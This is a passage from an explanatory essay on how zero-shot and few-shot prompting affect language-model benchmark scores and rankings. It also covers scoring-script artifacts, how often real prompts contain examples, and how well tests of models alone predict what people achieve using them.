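Tools raise the same difficulty. A model that solves an analogy by running code has solved it, but the result reflects the model and the code interpreter together. The objection is strongest when the claim is about out-of-the-box behaviour. If the claim is only that a model is sensitive to grammar, the direct method is fair, and requiring an explicit answer would test something else.

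### What matched conditions would look like

The simplest remedy is to test both people and models with and without practice. Suppose the results are:

| | No practice | Five practice questions with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 85% |
| Model | 40% | 84% |

Comparing practised people with an unpractised model gives a gap of 45 points. The gap is 20 points when neither has practised, which suggests that people are better at working out what the task is. It falls to 1 point when both have practised, which suggests that they are about equally good once they know the task.

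People and models should also have comparable working space and tools. If people can look back at the alphabet or use a pencil, the model should have room to write intermediate steps. If the model can run code, it should be compared with people who have a computer, unless the researcher only wants to show that a particular task demand caused the model to fail.

Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't guarantee that a task makes equal demands on them. Lewis and Mitchell found this when models scored lower with the instructions written for people. Millière and Rathkopf ask for similar demands, which a researcher can check by testing each demand separately in both people and models. For example, asking both for the next letter in a shuffled alphabet would show whether a failure on the full puzzle began with that step.

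The human score should also come from people who answered the same questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people samples from nine benchmarks on subjects such as morality, humour and social reasoning. On average, their answers agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, because participants rated each option on a sliding scale instead of picking one. But a model that matched every official label would not answer as most people do.

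## How much examples change the scores of current models

In 2020, examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on one set of factual questions. Recent instruction-tuned models usually do school mathematics as well without examples as with them, and GPT-5.2 gains only a point or two from them on most text classification tasks. Some gaps between scores with and without examples are still large, especially for small models and for tests that apply labels in an unfamiliar way. How to interpret a gap depends on whether the examples changed only the form of the answer, supplied missing information about the task, or helped with the task itself.

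### Right answers that the script misses

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested instruction-tuned models, mostly from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 families. They used the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in `\boxed{}`. Worked examples at first seemed to help on GSM8K, but the testing software took the last number in the model's text as its answer, even if it was outside the box.

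Suppose a problem says that a baker has 24 eggs and drops 3, and asks how many are left. Without examples, a model might finish like this:

```
24 - 3 = 21, so the baker can still use \boxed{21} of the 24 eggs.
```

After several examples that all end with the same phrase, it might write:

```
24 - 3 = 21. So the answer is \boxed{21}.
```

The arithmetic is identical, but the two scoring rules treat the answers differently:

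| Scoring rule | Without examples | After examples |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number | 24, wrong | 21, right |
| Take the number in the box | 21, right | 21, right |

In one case from the study, the model put the right answer, 6, in the box, but the script extracted 12. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to extract the boxed answer, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones. This first comparison was lopsided because they corrected only the zero-shot scores, but they used the corrected script for every prompt in their later accuracy comparisons.

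They also blanked out parts of the examples while still using the old script. Scores fell as they blanked out more, but examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" and what followed still helped. When the examples were completely blank, scores returned to the zero-shot level. Most of the apparent benefit had come from showing the model how to end its answer.

A scoring rule can also hide what a model does after seeing examples. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, using examples from its training set. The solutions there end with four hash signs and the answer. One of their scoring rules searched for that pattern, and the other asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

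| Examples in the prompt | Score from the hash signs | Score from the restated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The scores in the middle column rose because Qwen learned from the examples to type hash signs, not because it learned arithmetic. Its restated answers were slightly less accurate after 16 examples than after one. When the prompt had one example and also described the format in words, the hash-sign score was 83.3%, so the description helped about as much as adding more than a dozen examples.

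### Mathematics with the scoring corrected

With the corrected script, Cheng's team tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, such as taking the problems with the most steps or those most similar to the test question. Few-shot scores were usually no higher than the zero-shot score. When the team varied the number of examples, choosing complex problems occasionally gave a gain of about 0.2 points, or fewer than three questions on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly every choice of examples lowered the score.

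Such small gains are well within chance. If a model gets *b* questions right only with examples and *c* right only without them, out of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

LLaMA 3.1 8B got 91 GSM8K questions wrong both with eight examples and with none, another 92 wrong only with none, and 91 wrong only with eight. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is therefore √183 / 1,319, or about one point, so a difference of less than two points could easily be due to chance.

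Cheng and colleagues think strong models ignore the examples. To test this, they replaced half the words in the example solutions with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases the Qwen2.5 models scored about the same as before. Attention maps also showed that the models put little weight on the examples while answering.

Adding eight examples changed whether LLaMA was right on 183 questions, about one in seven, but the changes cancelled out in the average. Random sampling can't explain them, because the model always chose the most probable next token. Scrambling the solutions also left the example questions and the instruction about the box intact, so the experiment is good evidence only that these models didn't need the content of the solutions.

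Ordinary solutions may be too simple to teach a strong model anything, so Cheng's team used solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These worked better than the ordinary ones and occasionally beat the zero-shot score, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions to MATH problems. But the gains were small, and the models did not learn to check their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

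Examples still significantly improved the accuracy of weaker and older models, including LLaMA 3.2 1B, LLaMA 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is much smaller than the two 7B models, did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned from many worked solutions in training. The older models were already told to reason step by step and which format to use, so the examples probably helped with the mathematics itself. Some of the gain could still come from formatting if the older models sometimes left their answers unboxed.

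### Gains that need no examples

Asking a model to reason step by step can produce much of the gain that worked examples do, as Kojima's team found with older models. In experiments by Pushkin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% when the prompt contained only the problem. On one problem, it gave a wrong answer, reached the right one while explaining, then returned to the wrong one. Its best score with examples from GSM8K was 80.3%, compared with 81.4% with no examples and "Let's think step by step".

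The gap is much larger for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. *LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) reports that it scored 22.0% on GSM8K with no examples and 70.0% with eight. Aman attributes this to the model filling in easy tokens first and leaving words such as "therefore" until late, so that it commits to a result before the reasoning is in place. Worked examples give it a template for the order of the argument.

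The zero-shot run also had a lower token limit, 256 compared with 512 for the few-shot run. But Aman got 60.7% with no examples and the same 256 tokens by making the model fill the blanks in a more logical order, so neither the short limit nor an inability to do arithmetic can explain most of the failure. However, the model still had some help, because Aman trained the component that sets the order on 7,473 GSM8K solutions. The new order did not improve the score when the prompt included eight examples.

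LogicDiff's result comes from one model of an unusual design, so it is weak evidence about ordinary chat models. The gap was also much smaller on harder problems. On 500 problems from MATH, Aman reports a score of 23.6% for the same model without examples and lists a score of about 27% with examples.

### Tasks with unfamiliar labels

Mathematics problems have one right answer, and a clear instruction tells the model nearly everything it needs. In text classification, people can disagree about whether a tweet is ironic, for example, but the test counts only one view as correct. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing four, across five classification tasks. The table gives accuracy without and with examples, both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned step by step.

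| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 87.8 → 88.6 | 86.5 → 88.2 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 84.1 → 85.0 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 93.0 → 93.6 | 92.6 → 93.6 | 80.2 → 77.2 | 78.9 → 87.0 |
| Opinion in a film review | 94.5 → 96.0 | 95.2 → 96.2 | 92.1 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| Irony in a tweet | 85.4 → 86.7 | 85.5 → 89.0 | 49.1 → 61.7 | 66.5 → 78.2 |
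| Sarcasm in a tweet | 82.8 → 83.9 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 32.1 → 43.9 | 58.6 → 72.2 |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains as typically 1–3% for GPT-5.2 and often over 10% for Qwen3-8B. These are relative changes in F1, averaged over labels with rare and common labels weighted equally, so they don't match the differences in the table. GPT-5.2's smallest gain is three questions out of 500, which wouldn't be evidence of improvement on its own. But the model improved in all ten comparisons, so examples probably give it a small advantage.

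Qwen3-8B's 32.1% on sarcasm is worse than random guessing. A model can score that low on a yes-or-no task only if it differs from the labels in a consistent way, for instance by calling far too many tweets sarcastic. The people who wrote the tweets labelled them, and the instruction did not explain how they had decided. Four examples brought the model closer to their standard. Asking it to reason raised the score further, to 58.6%, so missing information was only part of the problem.

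Examples lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy once, when it had to name the type of answer a question needs without reasoning first. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on the examples. Four examples can't show all six types, such as a person or a place, so the model may have favoured the types in the examples. When it reasoned first, four examples raised its accuracy by eight points.

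Adding a detailed explanation of the task can raise scores above what examples alone achieve. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found in experiments on metaphor that small models scored close to chance without examples, while larger models needed them much less. With examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 61.0% on metaphorical sentences, and 81.5% when the prompt also explained the task step by step. The model could write only five tokens in either case, so the explanation did not help by giving it room to reason. It may have helped partly by getting the model to follow the answer format, because a reply counted as wrong if those five tokens did not include a permitted label.

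#### Labels for images

The largest gains for a leading commercial model come on questions about images. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, tested models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about microscope images and other data from materials science. On the 506 questions they made from image collections that specialists had already labelled, GPT-4o scored 52.2% without examples and 73.5% with 16. On the other 994, which came from figures in published papers, its score rose only from 62.6% to 65.2%.

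Much of the difference came from images of a titanium alloy, which a model had to sort into three kinds of microscopic structure. GPT-4o scored 60.3% without examples, 87.6% with two and 89.1% with 16. It scored 55.4% when asked to think step by step instead, so examples helped here and extra reasoning did not. Two examples can't show all three structures, so GPT-4o probably recognised the structures already and needed to see how the specialists applied the names. It gained less on images of steel, rising from 39.8% to 54.4% with 16 examples, while people scored 81.6%.

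A tester could check this interpretation by writing the specialists' criteria into the instruction. If the zero-shot score then rose to nearly 90%, the examples had supplied information about the task. If it stayed at 60%, GPT-4o had more likely learned from the images what to look for.

### When examples lower the score

Examples can lower a model's score when it already has an effective way of solving the problems. Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, scored 83.8% on GSM8K when Pushkin and colleagues gave it only the problem. With solutions from the GSM8K training set as examples, it scored at most 74.2%. With 16 solutions it had written itself, it scored 83.6%. Both sets of examples contained correct answers to problems from the same source, so the style of the solutions probably caused most of the loss.

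The evidence that examples lower scores is weaker for Qwen2.5-7B. Pushkin and colleagues report a drop of about five points, but one of their few-shot results is 87.6%, only a point below the model's score with the problem alone. Their warning about comparisons still applies. A new method that brought Mathstral to 84% would look like a ten-point improvement over its few-shot score but no improvement over its score with the problem alone.

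Developers and researchers reported similar harm soon after the first reasoning models appeared. Nori and colleagues found in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) that examples reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview on medical questions. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek said that few-shot prompts consistently made the model perform worse, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without examples.

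DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of the same model, also lost accuracy in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about everyday situations with altered rules. It solved everything without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped further, from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed almost perfect throughout. Examples can therefore also harm models that aren't built for reasoning, and the effect varies a good deal between models of the same kind. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that examples barely affected most of the strongest models on a test of everyday inference, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 6.8%.

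In 2025, OpenAI advised users of its reasoning models to try a prompt without examples first, then add some if they had complex requirements for the output. That same year, Anthropic recommended three to five examples to control the format and consistency of Claude's answers. These recommendations are compatible, since a product that needs every reply in the same layout may benefit from examples even if they don't improve accuracy.

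The newest model in these measurements is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Newer models probably need examples even less for mathematics and ordinary classification. There is less reason to assume this for tasks with private labelling schemes, because a model can't work out such a scheme from general ability alone.

### Changes in ranking

If examples raised every model's score by the same amount, a buyer comparing models could ignore them. The results on GSM8K from Pushkin and colleagues show how far from true this can be:

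| Prompt and scoring | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathstral-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 88.6% | 83.8% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 90.9% | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Eight examples, restated answer | 86.4% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| Eight examples, hash signs | 72.9% | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Llama scores lowest without examples and highest with eight examples and the hash-sign rule. Its lead over Qwen is due to the scoring rule and disappears when the models restate their answers, but its lead over Mathstral remains under both rules. Mathstral is ahead of Llama by 16.5 points when the prompt contains only the problem and behind by 6.8 points when it contains eight examples and the models restate their answers.

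Rankings also changed in the materials-science test. The table gives each model's accuracy on all 1,500 questions, by number of examples.

| Model | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.9% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.9% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 45.1% |

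The top-scoring model changes three times, although some of the margins are tiny. With 16 examples, Llama 4 Maverick leads GPT-4o by two questions. Claude's score falls with two examples and rises with four, and both changes are too large to be explained by which test questions happened to be chosen. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5, a smaller model, score zero with eight examples because they stop giving a valid option. The prompt has probably become too long for them to process.

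Examples are less likely to change which of two models ranks higher when one is far ahead. GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3-8B on all five of Guo's classification tasks, with and without examples, but the size of its lead was less stable. On the irony task with direct answers, the lead shrank from 36 points to 25 when both models were given four examples.

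## How far zero-shot tests resemble real use

One argument for zero-shot testing assumes that people rarely put solved examples in their prompts. This seems true of people who ask a chatbot questions, but it is less true of software products, where developers sometimes write examples into a prompt that the user never sees. Real prompts also differ from test questions in other ways, such as vague wording and attached documents.

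### Examples in chat messages

The lowest measured share of prompts with an example comes from an experiment by Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*. They asked 937 US adults to use ChatGPT to prepare for a discussion with neighbours about a topic such as vaccines or highway repairs. Of the 4,154 prompts in the usable conversations, only four (0.1%) included an example, and 6.2% used any of eight common prompting strategies, such as setting a length or asking for sources. Xue and colleagues point out that examples are less relevant to looking up information than to other tasks, so their figure is weak evidence of how people prompt a model to sort messages or write reports.

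Public chat logs cover a wider range of tasks. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the million conversations in *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size and comes from websites where people try out chatbots. There seems to be no published figure for the share of prompts in either collection that contain solved examples.

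The closest evidence concerns requests for stories. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found 275,635 such requests in a later version of WildChat and noted which ones included a sample story or excerpt to show the desired style or format. They describe these samples as rare, and only 2.6% of the 165,846 changes they classified in users' revisions were to prompts with a sample. This figure counts changes rather than prompts, so it gives more weight to people who revised a prompt many times, but it suggests that few prompts included a sample.

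A count of the WildChat prompts that contain examples might not describe people's habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, looked for groups of at least 100 conversations that began with the same 500 characters. Conversations using these repeated templates made up 39% of the version with 4.8 million conversations, and the ten most common templates accounted for over 15%. Many probably came from automated software, and the count would depend heavily on whether a few templates contained examples.

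Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* gives a much higher figure, reporting that the user "provides examples of what good looks like" in 41.1% of 9,830 conversations with Claude. This label sounds broader than a question with its answer, and would presumably cover a manager who pastes in last year's report and asks for a new one in the same style. The figure is also a share of whole conversations, so a single example could be enough for a long conversation to count.

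The manager's old report can guide a model much as a solved example does, because it shows the length, tone and headings of a good answer, but it doesn't show how to get from this year's figures to the finished text. A useful survey would therefore separately count prompts that pair an input with its output and prompts that contain only a sample output. Until someone does this, neither 0.1% nor 41.1% is a reliable estimate of how often people write few-shot prompts.

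### Examples inside software

Software often builds its prompts from a template, a fixed text with blanks for the user's question or document. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, analysed 2,163 templates from open-source applications and found examples of the desired response in 19.9% of them. The templates date from January 2024 or earlier, when models needed more help with output formats. A language model labelled the templates, with an average precision of 86% on a sample that people checked.

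Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts from Python code on GitHub. The most common technique was giving the model a role, such as a tutor or a search assistant, which made up over 45% of all the uses of prompting techniques they recorded. Samples of how the output should look, which they counted separately from few-shot examples, made up 3.34%. These percentages are not shares of prompts, because one prompt can use several techniques. Companies' private prompts may differ from those in public code.

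Examples were more common in chatbots built by people who had learned about few-shot prompting. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 chatbots that 87 college educators made during an online course on AI. Each had a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Worked examples appeared in 31% of the prompts. The share might have been lower without the course, although the educators ignored much of its other advice. Only 2% of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 13% still had unfilled blanks from the starter template.

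A student who types "Can you check my introduction?" into one of these chatbots has written a zero-shot message, but the model may receive it after two worked examples that the student didn't write. Studies of users' messages can't detect those examples, so they may underestimate how often models receive examples, even if they correctly find that people rarely write them.

### Vague requests

Test questions usually contain more information than real requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 first requests to coding agents with the tasks in two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix bugs and add features in real software projects. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and gave little or no other information. This was true of only 7% of the benchmark tasks. Benchmark tasks often also explain how to reproduce a bug and what the program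 should do instead.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. They removed most of the extra information and made the wording more casual, but kept the underlying tasks the same. Seven models' success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although those places were only one point apart on the original tasks.

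The missing information mattered much more than the casual wording. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do raised success by 8 points, while giving steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised success by up to 7 points.

Both sets of requests are zero-shot, yet the drop between them is larger than the point or two that GPT-5.2 gains from examples on most text classification tasks. For a strong model, the detail in a zero-shot request may therefore matter more than whether the test is zero-shot or few-shot. However, the drop may overstate the harm to users. A model could make a sensible repair that fails the benchmark's tests because the short request left out a requirement, and a real user could supply that requirement in the next message.

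### Documents, earlier turns and memory

Basmov and colleagues found that 89% of prompts in software supplied some context, such as a document or a conversation, and only 4% consisted of a bare task. The prompt that programmers had copied most often, with 580 appearances, is an instruction to answer a question from a supplied passage and to say so when the passage doesn't contain the answer. It has no solved examples, so a zero-shot test is suitable for predicting how well it will work. But the test should measure how well a model answers from a supplied passage, because a high score on trivia questions doesn't show that the model will use only what the passage contains.

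People who use chatbots for writing also supply text. According to National Review's report on a 2025 study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, writing accounted for about 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked the model to edit, translate or otherwise change their own text. This text is an input rather than an example, although it may reveal the style the user wants.

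Conversations also continue after the first answer. Anthropic found that users refined their requests or the model's answers in 85.7% of the conversations it studied. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a description of a teapot, corrects its tone and length, and then writes "Now do the kettle." The corrected description is still in the model's context and serves as an example, so the kettle request is effectively one-shot. A memory feature could have the same effect in a later conversation if it retrieves the corrected description.

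Some users instead revise their prompt and start a new conversation. When Deshmukh and colleagues traced revised story prompts to the earlier versions they most resembled, 94.2% of the earlier versions were in a different conversation. Without a memory feature, the model has no access to the previous attempt, so its task is still zero-shot. But the user has learned from earlier answers what to ask for, and a benchmark that uses one fixed prompt doesn't measure the resulting improvement.

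### Agents that read earlier work

The zero-shot label is harder to apply when an agent works in a repository (a project's collection of files) full of sample code. Suppose a program can already export reports as PDFs and spreadsheets, and a user asks an agent to add plain text. The request contains no examples, so the prompt is zero-shot. The agent then reads the code and tests for the two existing formats, which puts two finished solutions to almost the same task in its context.

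From that point, the agent is doing something close to a few-shot task. The match is closer still if the agent reads the project's history and finds an old request for a new format next to the code that fulfilled it, since the two form a question and answer. Files that only show how the project names its variables help less. Like a sample report, they show the expected style but don't solve a similar problem. A sample command in a tool description demonstrates the tool rather than the user's task.

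The agent's task still differs from an ordinary few-shot test because nobody has chosen or checked the examples, and the agent has to find them. If the spreadsheet code contains an old mistake, the agent may copy it. The agent's success therefore depends partly on how well it searches and whether it can tell good code from bad.

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench give the model a real repository, so their scores include help from existing code. They are therefore a better guide to work in an established project than in an empty folder. They are zero-shot only in the sense that the tester added no solved tasks to the request. A tester could measure how much the existing code helps by removing the most similar files and the project's history, then running the same tasks again. If the success rate fell sharply, much of the original score would have depended on examples in the repository.

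### A model alone and a person using it

Even a test with realistic prompts may not predict what people achieve with a model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. They asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, any source they liked. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

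| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms when describing the situation, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict these failures, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

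The second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with help from language models or with only the internet. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But 5.2% of the novices with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

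The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that help from models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial does show that testing models on written questions can't replace measuring what novices do at a laboratory bench, even when the models score high.

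A benchmark that scores only the model's answers can greatly overstate how often users succeed. Suppose users tell a model the important facts 70% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 95% of the time, and users act on a right answer 60% of the time. If all three steps are necessary, the overall success rate is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40%. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 99% would increase this by less than two points. Adding solved examples to the test prompt wouldn't help the tester predict the overall rate either, because most of the failures happen before or after the model answers.

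Both trials used models that are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts and explaining what to do next, which would help with the steps where people had trouble. Only a trial with people could measure how much it would help.

### Weighting the two scores

When the main uncertainty is how often prompts contain examples, a tester can combine the two scores. Suppose model A scores 70 without examples and 72 with them, while model B scores 62 and 80. If a share *q* of prompts contain examples, the expected scores are

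$$E_A = 70(1-q) + 72q = 70 + 2q$$

$$E_B = 62(1-q) + 80q = 62 + 18q$$

The two are equal when 8 = 16*q*, so *q* is one half. Model A is better when *q* is below one half, and model B is better when it is above. The table applies the formula to the shares measured in the studies above, as if each were a share of all prompts.

| Where the share comes from | Share with examples | Model A | Model B |
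|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to ChatGPT in the US experiment | 0.1% | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Templates in open-source applications | 19.9% | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Educators' chatbots | 31% | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Conversations with Claude | 41.1% | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| A product with examples in every prompt | 100% | 72.0 | 80.0 |

Model A leads at all four measured shares, so the zero-shot ranking would be right for each of these groups as a whole. But its lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.4, and the shares are rough. A share of templates may differ from a share of messages, since one popular application may send more prompts than a thousand others. The calculation also assumes that prompts with and without examples involve equally difficult tasks. If people add examples mainly when a plain request has failed, benchmark scores would not carry over to real use.

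An average over many products is of little use to a company choosing a model for one of them. That product's template either contains examples or doesn't, so *q* is usually 0 or 1. If the company can write good examples, it should choose model B, even if four out of five other products don't use any. This choice is based on the best result the company can get, as in a test of ceiling performance, but the method is easy to put into practice.

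A zero-shot test most closely resembles use by someone who types a clear, self-contained question into a new chat, or by a product that sends clear instructions without examples. Such products are probably common, since most of the open-source templates that Mao and colleagues studied lacked examples. The test is less like use by someone who writes a vague request and corrects the answer over several turns, and its score can mislead when a product has examples in its system prompt. For someone buying a coding agent, a zero-shot test is more useful if it gives the model a real repository and requests as brief as those the buyer's own programmers write.
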